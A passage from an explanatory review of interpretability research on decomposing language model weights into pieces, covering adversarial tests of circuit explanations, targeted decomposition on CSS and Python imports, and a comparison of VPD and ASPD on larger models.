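The number of pieces in an explanation depends heavily on how researchers remove the rest. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of pieces that would still predict "her" with everything else removed. They found that six were enough and raised the probability to 0.895. Some of the six carry the information that the princess is female, and others respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

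The probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could put back parts of the other pieces. A new search that included an adversary kept 150 pieces, which still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack. The six pieces probably show the main route to the answer but leave out the pieces that suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have this problem. The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama may have it too, because their test fixed all other neurons at their averages and did not try other combinations.

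But a stricter test is not always better. Under superposition, unused mechanisms cause small amounts of interference that mostly cancel out. An adversary can choose to remove just the mechanisms that push the output one way, so the rest no longer cancel out and an unused mechanism looks important. Testing pieces separately is also stricter than testing whole components, because the adversary can remove half of a mechanism and keep the other half.

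The researchers have no principle for choosing how strong the attack should be, and their decomposition withstands only a limited one. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions don't change. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search and about 25 after 160 steps.

### Narrower targets and larger models

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, so Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the parts that matter for chosen texts and put everything else in the leftover pieces. For CSS, a language that describes the appearance of web pages, they found 1,638 pieces in the same four-layer model, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of these pieces still predicted CSS fairly well but failed on English and on other programming languages.

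They also tested a 12-layer model on two lines of Python that it completes as "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Swapping the write directions of selected pieces made the model complete numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. The pieces had not been trained to work after being swapped, so this is good evidence that they carry out the two completions, although short memorised phrases are an easy case for the method.

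The choice of texts also affects how finely the method divides the weights. On these two prompts, the four-layer model uses 1,708 pieces of the full decomposition, but the targeted version found only 77. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that pieces can merge into one if they are always active together, in constant proportions, in the chosen texts. The method can also miss duplicate mechanisms, since one copy is enough to reproduce the output. It missed many duplicates in a toy model built to contain them.

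In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models and got poor results. They compared it with their own method, ASPD, which ties each piece of a matrix to a feature in the activations. ASPD uses the same sparse code to reconstruct the activations and to switch the pieces on and off. Training also compares the pieces' output directly with that of the original matrix, without using the model's final prediction.

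The table gives the share of odd texts that a language model identified; guessing would identify 20%. It also shows how well the researchers could change one chosen feature by removing pieces, without affecting other features. On the second measure, a score of 1 means the removal worked no better than removing random pieces.

| Model | Odd text, VPD | Odd text, ASPD | Editing, VPD | Editing, ASPD |
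|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

These results cast doubt on whether VPD works beyond small models, but the test may understate how well it can work. Cao and colleagues trained it on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion in the original study, and used the same penalty coefficients for all three models. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that some of these coefficients usually need tuning for each new model. Still, ignoring low importances, which had helped in the small model, left VPD's scores on the two larger models near chance.

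ASPD scores better than VPD partly because its training drops two of VPD's requirements, that the pieces add up to the original weights and that the unused ones can be removed in any combination. It also depends on a sparse code much like an SAE's, so it may bring back the feature splitting that VPD was meant to avoid.
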